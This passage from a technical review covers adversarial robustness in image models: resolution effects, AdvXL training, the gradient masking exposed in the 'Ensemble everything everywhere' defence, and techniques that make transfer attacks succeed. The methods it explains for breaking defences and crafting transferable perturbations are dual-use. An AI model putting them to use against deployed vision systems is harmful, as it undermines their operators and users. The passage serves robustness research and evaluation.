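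Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked images at two resolutions while keeping the model and the clean image the same. An out-of-distribution detector judges whether an image belongs to the kind of data a model was trained on. Fort's detector used a large vision transformer with an input resolution of 384×384 to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Both datasets consist of 32×32 images, which the software enlarges to 384×384. Fort attacked the detector by changing either the enlarged image, which has 442,368 values, or the original, which has 3,072.

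Each result is an AUROC score, the probability that the detector correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each dataset. Guessing gives 50%. Both scoring methods compare an image's features with those of the training classes, and the relative version also subtracts a score for the training data as a whole. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255.

| Scoring method | No attack | Attack on the 32×32 image | Attack on the 384×384 image |
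|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 93.1% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 90.1% | 71.8% |

The detector's weights were the same in both attacks, so the difference must come from the attacker's options. The perturbation from the small-image attack was not much shorter overall, since enlarging an image enlarges its perturbation too. A change of 1/255 to every value in a 32×32 image has a length of 0.2, but once each pixel covers a 12×12 area, the length is up to 2.6, the same as the maximum for a direct attack on the enlarged image. The attacker who works on the small image lacks only the ability to add fine patterns, because enlargement turns every change into a smooth patch. Similarly, an attacker can move a single neuron with a 224×224 input by 9.7 when attacking that input directly, but only by 1.4 when working through a 32×32 original.

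The comparison used only 32 images and a simple iterated gradient-sign attack, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The benefit Fort attributes to lower-resolution images exists only if the attacker has to submit the small image, since the same detector is fragile when the attacker can alter its actual input. All of these experiments gave the attacker access to the target model's gradients, so they do not measure transfer to unseen models.

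## Robust accuracy at different resolutions

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly while someone attacks them within a stated budget. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure, so the measure combines two quantities:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{survival rate}.$$

The survival rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The previous section's experiments on photographs measured only this rate, and it was lower for larger inputs. A higher resolution can lower the survival rate and still raise robust accuracy if the model correctly classifies enough additional images before the attack.

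### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the smallest change per pixel value, in 255ths, that fools a model on each of ten images. A dash means the model is wrong without any attack.

| Resolution | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| High | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | – | – |

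Every image that the model recognizes at low resolution is easier to attack at high resolution. With an attack budget of 4/255, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack falls from 83% to 75%. Robust accuracy still rises from 50% to 60%, because clean accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

The gain depends on images G and H, which went from wrong to comfortably right. If a change of 1/255 had been enough to fool the model on both, clean accuracy would still have risen to 80%, but robust accuracy would have fallen to 40%.

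With a budget of 6/255, the result reverses, and robust accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. The linear approximation from the previous section suggests why. Let $M$ be the model's margin on an image, meaning the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, and let $G$ be the L1 norm of the margin's gradient. The image survives if

$$M > \epsilon\, G.$$

Raising the resolution can increase both $M$ and $G$. The extra margin does not depend on the budget $\epsilon$, but the extra damage is proportional to it, so a large enough budget cancels the benefit.

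### Testing above the training size

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) looked for this trade-off in real models. They adversarially trained vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks on 224×224 images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 without further training. In some of the models, a convolutional stem (a few small overlapping filters) replaced the usual first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches.

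Singh and colleagues used AutoAttack for their main results, running it on the 5,000 ImageNet validation images selected by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning, three with full access to the model and one without. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) describes it as the de facto standard test.

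All the models were most robust at a resolution of 256 or 288, above their training resolution. The table shows the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem.

| Budget | 192 | 224 (training size) | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
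| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At 288, the model gains 1.7 points with a budget of 2/255 and 1.1 with 4/255, but loses 0.6 with 8/255. At 320, it loses 2.5 points with 8/255. Singh and colleagues explain that, at higher resolution, the attack strengthens too quickly as the budget grows for the improvement in clean accuracy to offset it.

The survival rate is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. With a budget of 4/255, it is 73.9% at 224, 74.5% at 256 and 73.6% at 288. Robust accuracy improves at 256 because both clean accuracy and the survival rate are higher than at 224, even though the attacker has 31% more values to change. At 288, the improvement over 224 comes entirely from clean accuracy. With a budget of 8/255, the survival rate drops from 40.1% at 224 to 36.1% at 320, and the gain in clean accuracy is too small to compensate.

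A test size somewhat above 224 corrects the mismatch in apparent object size, which is a likely reason for the improvement. A model should be right more often, and by a wider margin, when objects appear at a familiar size. The results at 192 fit this explanation, since the survival rate falls to 71.5% even though the attacker has fewer values to change.

Clean and robust accuracy don't always improve together. At a resolution of 256, a ConvNeXt-T without the stem gained 0.8 points in robust accuracy and nothing in clean accuracy, while a ViT-S gained 0.7 points in clean accuracy and only 0.2 in robust accuracy. The evaluation used the same 5,000 images at every resolution, which makes small differences more reliable, but a difference of 0.2 points is only ten images.

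All of these models were trained at 224, so the results apply only to the choice of test resolution. They don't show that a model trained at 288 would be more robust than one trained at 224.

The effect of resolution looks much larger under a fixed L2 budget than under a fixed per-value budget. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a larger ConvNeXt-L at 224 and 320. At the higher resolution, robust accuracy rises from 57.7% to 59.4% with a per-value budget of 4/255, and from 47.0% to 56.2% with an L2 budget of 2. But that L2 budget allows a typical change of 1.3/255 per value at 224 and only 0.9/255 at 320. When Singh and colleagues increased the L2 budget in proportion to the side length, the gains in L2 robustness were marginal.

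### Adversarial training that starts small

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack. Wang and colleagues reduced the compute with AdvXL, which does most of the training on small images with a weak attack, then finishes on full-size images with a stronger one. In the default version, the model first trains at 112×112 on adversarial examples made with one gradient step, then briefly at 224×224 with three steps.

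Image size varied only in the main training stage, in which a ViT-B was trained on ImageNet for 200 epochs. The model was then fine-tuned for 20 epochs at a resolution of 224. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Images in the main stage | Relative computation | Clean | Robust | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
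| Full, 224×224 | 1.00 | 75.5 | 54.5 | 72.2 |
| Resized to 160×160 | 0.50 | 74.7 | 53.9 | 72.2 |
| Resized to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 | 71.9 |
| Resized to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
| Block masking, half hidden | 0.50 | 72.3 | 52.0 | 71.9 |
| Block masking, three quarters hidden | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 | 69.8 |
| Random masking, half hidden | 0.50 | 72.0 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Random masking, three quarters hidden | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 | 69.1 |

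Training mostly on smaller, 112×112 images lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but it barely changed the survival rate, which is the share of correctly recognized images that the model still recognizes under attack. Resizing images also worked better than masking them for the same training compute, as it mostly did in CLIP training.

In this comparison, the full-size model received the same fine-tuning as the others, a control that *DeiT III* lacked. Low resolution did not improve accuracy, so there is no sign of a regularising effect. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the benefit in *DeiT III* was clear only for a model seven times larger, trained four times as long. Adversarial training is also a strong regulariser, which would leave less for low resolution to add.

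The full-size stage is essential for robustness. It raised the clean accuracy of the model trained at 112×112 from 68.5% to 73.0%, and its robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. Both the image size and the attack changed in this stage, but Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning at 224×224 with the original one-step attack, which gave 75.0% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy. Full-size training therefore accounts for 11.3 of the 13.2 points gained in robust accuracy. The stronger attack added the other 1.9 but lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. Using the same amount of computation for more low-resolution training instead gave much worse results.

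Attacks of one, two or three steps in the main stage all led to a final robust accuracy of about 52.5%, although three steps took twice as much compute as one.

These savings allowed Wang and colleagues to train much larger models on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Such images have no class labels, so the model learned to match each attacked image to its caption, as encoded by a frozen CLIP text model. The final schedule had three stages:

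| Image size | Images seen | Patches per image |
|---|---|---|
| 84×84 | 5.12 billion | 36 |
| 224×224 | 38.4 million | 256 |
| 336×336 | 6.4 million | 576 |

About 99% of the images processed in training were 84×84. The largest version, a ViT-g with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The previous best under AutoAttack was 59.6%, and the best model of Debenedetti and colleagues had reached 47.6% two years before. Training took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best model. Using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken roughly 20 times more computation than that.

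Low resolution contributed to the record mainly by reducing the compute needed to train at that scale. With image sizes unchanged, ViT-L gained 1.4 points of robust accuracy from replacing ImageNet with a dataset ten times larger, and another 2.2 from training on it for longer. The 336×336 stage probably helped a little. A smaller model, ViT-H, scored 68.2% under 20-step PGD without that stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack with it, even though AutoAttack is usually the harder test.

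When Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added generated images to adversarial training on ImageNet, the loss began to oscillate, which led to overfitting (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*).

### Robust encoders in multimodal models

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, usually rely on a pretrained vision encoder, often CLIP. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, an open multimodal model, with AdvXL encoders and trained the combined system in the usual way.

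Under strong attacks, the AdvXL systems outperformed systems that use a CLIP encoder fine-tuned to resist attacks while keeping its outputs close to the original encoder's. This constraint lets developers swap the new encoder into an existing model, but it limits how robust the encoder can become. The AdvXL systems scored an average of 28 points higher in image captioning on CIDEr, which measures a caption's similarity to captions written by people. Their accuracy in answering questions was 11.7 percentage points higher.

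Adversarial training of the combined system added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 points of question-answering accuracy, but only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training made the system worse on both clean and attacked images, so the language model apparently could not learn to correct for fragile visual features.

Malik and colleagues attribute the advantage of the AdvXL encoders to adversarial training on captioned images rather than to scale alone. They tested other adversarially trained encoders by fitting a linear map from each encoder's output to CLIP's, then classifying attacked images by class name. Encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse than AdvXL. But those encoders had seen far fewer images, so the test doesn't separate the effect of captions from that of scale. It also doesn't measure the effect of the 84×84 images that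 made up most of AdvXL's training.

### Several resolutions in one input

The models described so far receive each image at one size. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that gives the network several sizes at once and needs no adversarial training. For a 32×32 CIFAR image $x$, the software makes copies at resolutions $r$ of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarges each to the original size:

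$$x_r = \mathrm{up}\big(\mathrm{down}(x, r) + n_1\big) + n_2.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are random noise. The software also randomly shifts each copy by up to three pixels and makes small random changes to its contrast and colour. It then stacks the four copies into one input with 12 numbers per pixel instead of three.

The attacker still controls only the 3,072 numbers of the original image, so a single perturbation has to work against all four copies. A fine pattern that survives in the 32×32 copy mostly averages out in the 4×4 one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to human vision, in which small eye movements supply many slightly different views of the same object.

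The other half of the defence combines predictions from several layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that an attack that makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car often leaves the intermediate layers still favouring "dog". They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers. Averaging the classifiers' scores would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest, so they used a rule called CrossMax:

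1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest of the resulting scores across layers (or the median, when combining separate networks), and choose the class with the highest result.

As an invented example with the median, suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" scores of (5, 3), (4, 2) and (0, 12). The averages are 3.0 and 5.7, so averaging would choose "dog" because of the third layer alone. After step 1 the scores are (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−12, 0), and step 2 changes nothing. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax chooses "cat".

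With a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%. Both higher figures exceed the top RobustBench scores as of April 2026, which were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The models with those top scores use adversarial training with many millions of synthetic images.

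Another apparent strength of the defence was that attacks on it produced recognizable shapes, while attacks on most networks produce what looks like noise. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce recognizable shapes too, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized that a model whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people will also be robust.

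### Gradients that mislead the evaluator

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of this robustness was illusory. They trained the defence with its public code, and it reached 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The 72% came from larger models that were trained for longer and were not public. They then built stronger attacks with the same budget of 8/255.

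| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The problem was gradient masking, where a model's gradient doesn't point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. An attack that follows the gradient misses these examples, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the model is robust.

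Randomness was one cause. The noise and shifts differ each time the model runs, so each gradient step responds partly to an accident of that run. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found a surface covered in spikes, and it became much smoother once they fixed the random choices. The attacker's remedy is to average the gradient over $K$ random versions $t_k(x)$ of the image:

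$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x J\big(t_k(x), y\big).$$

Accidents of single runs then largely cancel out. Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 versions per step.

The other cause was CrossMax, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did little to stop them from working. Its output for each class depends on whichever layer currently ranks third, and this changes as the attack proceeds. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average in a copy of the model, computed adversarial examples on that copy, and used them against the full defence. This adversarial transfer between two models with identical weights worked far better than attacking the defended model directly.

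An existing check would have revealed the weakness of the original evaluation. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every test image is guaranteed to have a nearby adversarial example, then runs the attack on the altered model. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the original attack succeeded in only 60% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so the final figures could easily be off by several percentage points, but not by enough to support the original claim. The remaining 11% on CIFAR-10 may reflect a little real robustness, since an ordinary network scores 0% on RobustBench with the same budget, or it may only mean that a stronger attack exists. They did not test the multi-resolution input separately, so its contribution is unknown.

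The perturbations were indeed recognizable, but this was poor evidence of robustness. Robust models tend to have readable gradients, but so do some models that are not robust. Zhang and colleagues point out that ME-Net, an earlier defence, had already shown both readable perturbations and low robustness.

Zhang and colleagues' first version also contained an error, which Fort found. That version ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. For the corrected version, they saved the finished images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

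This history helps explain why the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only models whose gradients are generally not zero and whose predictions involve no randomness or optimization loop. Croce and colleagues set these rules because defences that break them often just make gradient-based attacks harder. Random transformations can still help against an attacker who doesn't expect them. Malik and colleagues found that applying strong ones to the input raised an ordinary multimodal model from almost no robustness to about the level of the robust models. Their attacker knew the model's weights but not that the defender would alter the image. An attacker who did know could average over the transformations, as Zhang and colleagues did.

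## What makes an adversarial example transfer

An adversarial example transfers when the changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. For small perturbations, this depends on how well the two models' gradients align. An attack can overfit the surrogate, fooling it almost every time but other models only occasionally. Making the surrogate slightly robust, or training it to reach a flatter minimum of the loss, can improve transfer by tens of percentage points. Mixup and some other augmentations make a surrogate more accurate but its adversarial examples less transferable. If the target takes images of a different size, the perturbation must also survive resizing, which removes fine patterns but preserves smooth ones.

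### Gradient alignment

Let $g_F$ and $g_G$ be the loss gradients of the surrogate $F$ and the target $G$ at the original image. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by the inner product $g_G\cdot\delta$. The attacker doesn't know $g_G$ and follows $g_F$ instead. With an L2 budget this means $\delta=\epsilon\,g_F/\|g_F\|_2$, and the target's loss rises by

$$g_G\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g_G\|_2\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta=\frac{g_F\cdot g_G}{\|g_F\|_2\,\|g_G\|_2}.$$

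An attacker with access to the target could follow $g_G$ and raise the loss by $\epsilon\,\|g_G\|_2$. The cosine, called gradient similarity, is the fraction of this increase the attacker gets by following the surrogate's gradient $g_F$ instead. The length of $g_F$ cancels out, so a surrogate that is easy to fool is not necessarily a good one. A higher input resolution could therefore make a model more vulnerable without making the examples computed on it transfer better.

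A gradient-sign step similarly raises the target's loss by $\epsilon\,\|g_G\|_1(2a-1)$, where $a$ is the share of the target's total absolute gradient at input values where the two gradients have the same sign. If $a$ is 60%, the attack has 20% of the effect of a direct attack.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the input gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the gradients are far more aligned than chance would produce. Still, by the first-order estimate, an L2 attack through the surrogate needs a perturbation about seven times as long as a direct attack does. Transfer attacks often succeed anyway because the usual perturbation budgets are many times larger than a direct attack on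 an ordinary network needs.

Gradient alignment can't fully explain transfer, because the cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, while transfer is not. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested adversarial images from each of 18 ImageNet networks on the other 17. Images made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but Inception-v2's images did not transfer well to VGG. The two VGG networks were the best surrogates for every attack. Some of these perturbations changed pixels by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, nearly five times the usual 16/255, and a gradient at the original image is weak evidence of how a model behaves that far away.

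### Overfitting to the surrogate

In an invented example, a perturbation has two components, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and its total length can be at most 1. The margins of the surrogate and the target are

$$M_F = 4 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2, \qquad M_G = 3.5 - 5\delta_1.$$

A model makes a mistake when its margin is negative.

| Perturbation $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ | Surrogate's margin | Target's margin |
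|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the best attack on the surrogate | −1 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0), the best attack on the target | 1 | −1.5 |

An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient chooses (0.6, 0.8), which fools the surrogate but not the target. The cosine between the gradients is 0.6, so the target's margin falls by 3 points instead of the 5 from a direct attack. The perturbation (0.8, 0.6) fools both models and is only slightly less effective on the surrogate. The attacker's choice overfits the surrogate because it gains a little on that model by using more of $\delta_2$, which has no effect on the target, and less of $\delta_1$, which works on both.

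Because real networks are not linear, an attack with many steps can exploit local bends in the surrogate's loss and transfer less well than a single-step attack. Dong and colleagues saw this with Inception networks, and the benchmark of transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues shows it too. In that benchmark, a single gradient-sign step fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 49.2% of images but fooled VGG-16 on 54.6%, while the ten-step attack fooled VGG-16 on 36.5%. Some of the difference may arise because the single-step perturbation is larger overall, since it changes every value by the full budget, while repeated steps can partly cancel out.

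Attackers can reduce overfitting to the surrogate without changing the surrogate itself. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using the average gradient at random nearby points, which makes the attack less sensitive to local curvature in the surrogate's loss. In the same benchmark, adding variance tuning to a momentum attack raised the success rate from 57.9% to 70.8% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 31.9% on a vision transformer. The success rate on the surrogate was above 99% with or without variance tuning, so it did not reflect the improvement in transfer.

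### Slightly robust surrogates

The other approach is to train a better surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed in the L2 budget of their adversarial training. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and assigned each a random wrong class as its target. The attack took 300 steps within a budget of 16/255 to maximise the surrogate's score for the target class. The table shows how often the unseen model predicted the target class.

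| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Trained with budget 0.1 | Trained with budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, changes each value by about 0.07/255, far less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Yet training against such perturbations nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on the vision transformer. Any change in training that happens to add a little robustness might therefore improve transfer for that reason alone.

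Success on the convolutional targets peaked at a budget of about 0.1. The best budget was larger for the transformers and depended on the attack's loss function. With the usual cross-entropy loss, success on VGG-16 was 9.6% for the ordinary surrogate, 59.4% at a budget of 0.1 and 69.3% at a budget of 1. Against adversarially trained targets, attacks from ordinary surrogates almost never worked, and success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

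Springer and colleagues explain the peak by the features that each network uses. Ordinary networks rely partly on fragile features, which a small perturbation can alter, and two such networks may rely on different ones. A slightly robust network shares features with all of these networks. A very robust network ignores many of the fragile features, so an attack on it leaves them unchanged, and the ordinary target still classifies the image correctly.

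### Smoothness and similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain the same peak by a trade-off between gradient similarity and smoothness. They define smoothness by $\sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, averaged over images. A smaller $\sigma$ means a smoother model. To first order in $\delta$, and if $\sigma$ is also the largest eigenvalue in absolute value,

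$$\|\nabla L(x+\delta)-\nabla L(x)\|_2 \lesssim \sigma\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

If $\sigma$ is small, a direction that raises the surrogate's loss at the original image keeps raising it as the perturbation grows. Adversarial training penalises $\sigma$, because at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\sigma\epsilon^2/2$.

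In one set of measurements, even a small training budget made the surrogate much smoother, but larger budgets added little. Gradient similarity declined gradually as the budget grew. Transfer therefore improved at first, while the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity, and then worsened at larger budgets.

They also give a lower bound on the probability of transfer, $C-k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image and $C$ is larger for smoother surrogates. Under the approximations they use, $k$ is about 1.4 and $C$ can't exceed 1. The bound shows that gradient similarity and surrogate smoothness matter, but it is negative at a cosine similarity of 0.141, so it can't predict real success rates.

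The correlations are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates in many ways on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tested each against four targets at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Similarity and smoothness together explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success rates, depending on the target and budget. Similarity mattered most at small budgets, and smoothness mattered more as the budget grew, as expected if the gradient has to remain useful over a longer distance.

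Zhang and colleagues found that a surrogate's clean accuracy was only weakly related to transfer, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.29. But they deliberately kept their surrogates fairly accurate, so their results don't cover much less accurate surrogates, such as an ordinary ResNet-50 at 64×64.

### Early stopping and flat minima

Training a surrogate for too long can also make its adversarial examples transfer less well. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten after epochs 50 and 100. They generated adversarial examples from the network at every epoch and tested them on ten other networks. Transfer to every target peaked between epochs 51 and 55, then declined. The peak moved when they moved the learning rate cut, and there was no peak when they kept the learning rate constant.

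The peaks coincided with sudden drops in sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. (Smoothness, by contrast, concerns changes to the image.) After each cut, the network settled into a lower and initially flatter region of the loss, and with further training it moved into a narrower one. Gubri and colleagues therefore tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains the weights $w$ to keep the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of radius $\rho$:

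$$\min_w \max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho} L(w+e).$$

The table gives average success rates on ten targets for ResNet-50 surrogates at a budget of 4/255. Weight averaging, another way to reach a flatter region, uses the mean of the weights from the last quarter of training.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary, stopped at the best epoch | 20.0 | 70.2 |
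| Weight averaging | 20.8 | 60.3 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7 | 62.5 |
| SAM with a large neighbourhood | 48.8 | 85.5 |

Early stopping added 14 points on CIFAR-10 but only two on ImageNet. Slight adversarial training helped far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. SAM helped greatly on both but required about twice the computation of ordinary training.

An older explanation for why early stopping improves transfer, that networks learn robust features before fragile ones, seems to be wrong. Gubri and colleagues tested it by training surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly fragile ones. The explanation predicts that transfer from the surrogate trained on fragile features should improve as training goes on, but transfer from both surrogates peaked early and then declined. This result doesn't contradict the benefit of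 slight adversarial training.

It is less clear why flatness in the weights should help against a different network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SAM made CIFAR-10 surrogates only moderately smoother but raised their cosine similarity with VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196. They speculate that attacking a SAM model is somewhat like attacking the average of many models. On ImageNette, directly penalising the size of the input gradient worked better than SAM.

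Fine-tuning a surrogate can change transfer even when the images stay the same. One method trains a finished network for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way and attacks them all. In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet tests, this raised average success from 17.8% to 53.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the same method with ordinary updates to a CIFAR-10 surrogate trained with SAM and a gradient penalty, success on ResNet-50 fell from 81.2% to 73.8%. An experiment that fine-tunes a surrogate at a new resolution therefore needs a control with the same fine-tuning at the old one.

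### More accurate but less transferable

Zhang and colleagues found that some methods that help a model generalise to new images clearly do not help its adversarial examples transfer to new models. Most of these methods are augmentations. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels, cutout hides part of each image, and label smoothing assigns some probability to the wrong classes. The table shows results for ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, with a PGD attack at a budget of 8/255.

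| Surrogate training | Test accuracy | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Mixup, 10% of images | 95.0 | 57.1 | 49.1 |
| Mixup, 90% of images | 96.1 | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| CutMix, 90% of images | 95.9 | 19.5 | 15.7 |
| Cutout, largest masks | 95.8 | 63.9 | 53.1 |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 94.4 | 50.7 | 46.8 |
| Slight adversarial training | 94.3 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
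| Penalty on the input gradient | 92.8 | 96.0 | 93.2 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 97.5 | 94.1 |

The strongest mixup gave the highest accuracy in the table and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, but it reduced attack success on ResNet-50 by nearly 50 points. The gradient penalty produced the least accurate surrogate, which had the largest gap but was among the most transferable. SAM improved both accuracy and transfer, but it does not always improve accuracy. When Gubri and colleagues enlarged its neighbourhood for an ImageNet ResNet-18, transfer improved but accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.9%, below the 69.8% of ordinary training. Stronger weight decay, a standard regulariser, made transfer worse.

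In Zhang and colleagues' account, augmentation harms transfer because it shifts the training distribution. A surrogate trained on altered images or labels has gradients less like those of a target trained on the originals. Mixup lowered the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.035. Augmentations that alter the labels reduced similarity more than cutout, which alters only the images.

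A surrogate trained the same way as its target can be more similar to it and still produce examples that transfer less well, if the surrogate is poor in other respects, such as smoothness. The cosine similarity with a mixup target was 0.160 for a mixup surrogate and 0.038 for an ordinary one. Yet the ordinary surrogate's examples fooled the mixup-trained VGG-16 more often (69.3% against 54.4%).

Vision transformers are usually trained with strong augmentation, which may be one reason they make weak surrogates. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ViT-B/16 with a version trained using SAM. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%), but its adversarial examples transferred better to all six convolutional targets, by 11 to 32 points. It was also trained from scratch on ImageNet, without the standard model's larger pretraining dataset and strong augmentation, so the improvement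 may not be due to SAM alone.

Low-resolution training also changes the training images, though not the labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test it, and even if it does act as a regulariser, these results give no reason to assume that it improves transfer.

### Patterns that survive resizing

Software that halves the size of an image often replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with its average. Here are two perturbations of one block, in 255ths:

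$$\begin{pmatrix}+8 & -8\\ -8 & +8\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;0, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}+8 & +8\\ +8 & +8\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;+8.$$

A one-pixel checkerboard and a smooth patch can both use the full budget of 8/255, but halving the resolution by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels cancels the checkerboard and leaves the patch at full strength. A checkerboard with squares two pixels wide would survive the first halving and cancel out at the second. If each of the four changes in a block is +8 or −8 at random, their average has a typical size of 4, so a noise-like perturbation loses half its strength per pixel.

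To apply the invented example from earlier to this situation, let $\delta_1$ be the strength of a smooth pattern and $\delta_2$ the strength of a checkerboard. A target that halves the resolution of every image before classifying it can't respond to $\delta_2$, so $\delta_2$ would not appear in its margin. An attacker limited to smooth patterns would choose (1, 0), which fools the target but not the surrogate, whose margin is still 1.

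### Low-frequency perturbations

Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies, meaning broad and smooth patterns, might help it transfer because resizing preserves these patterns and the attacker can't exploit fine details that matter only to the surrogate model. The restriction also weakens the attack on the surrogate, since fewer patterns are available.

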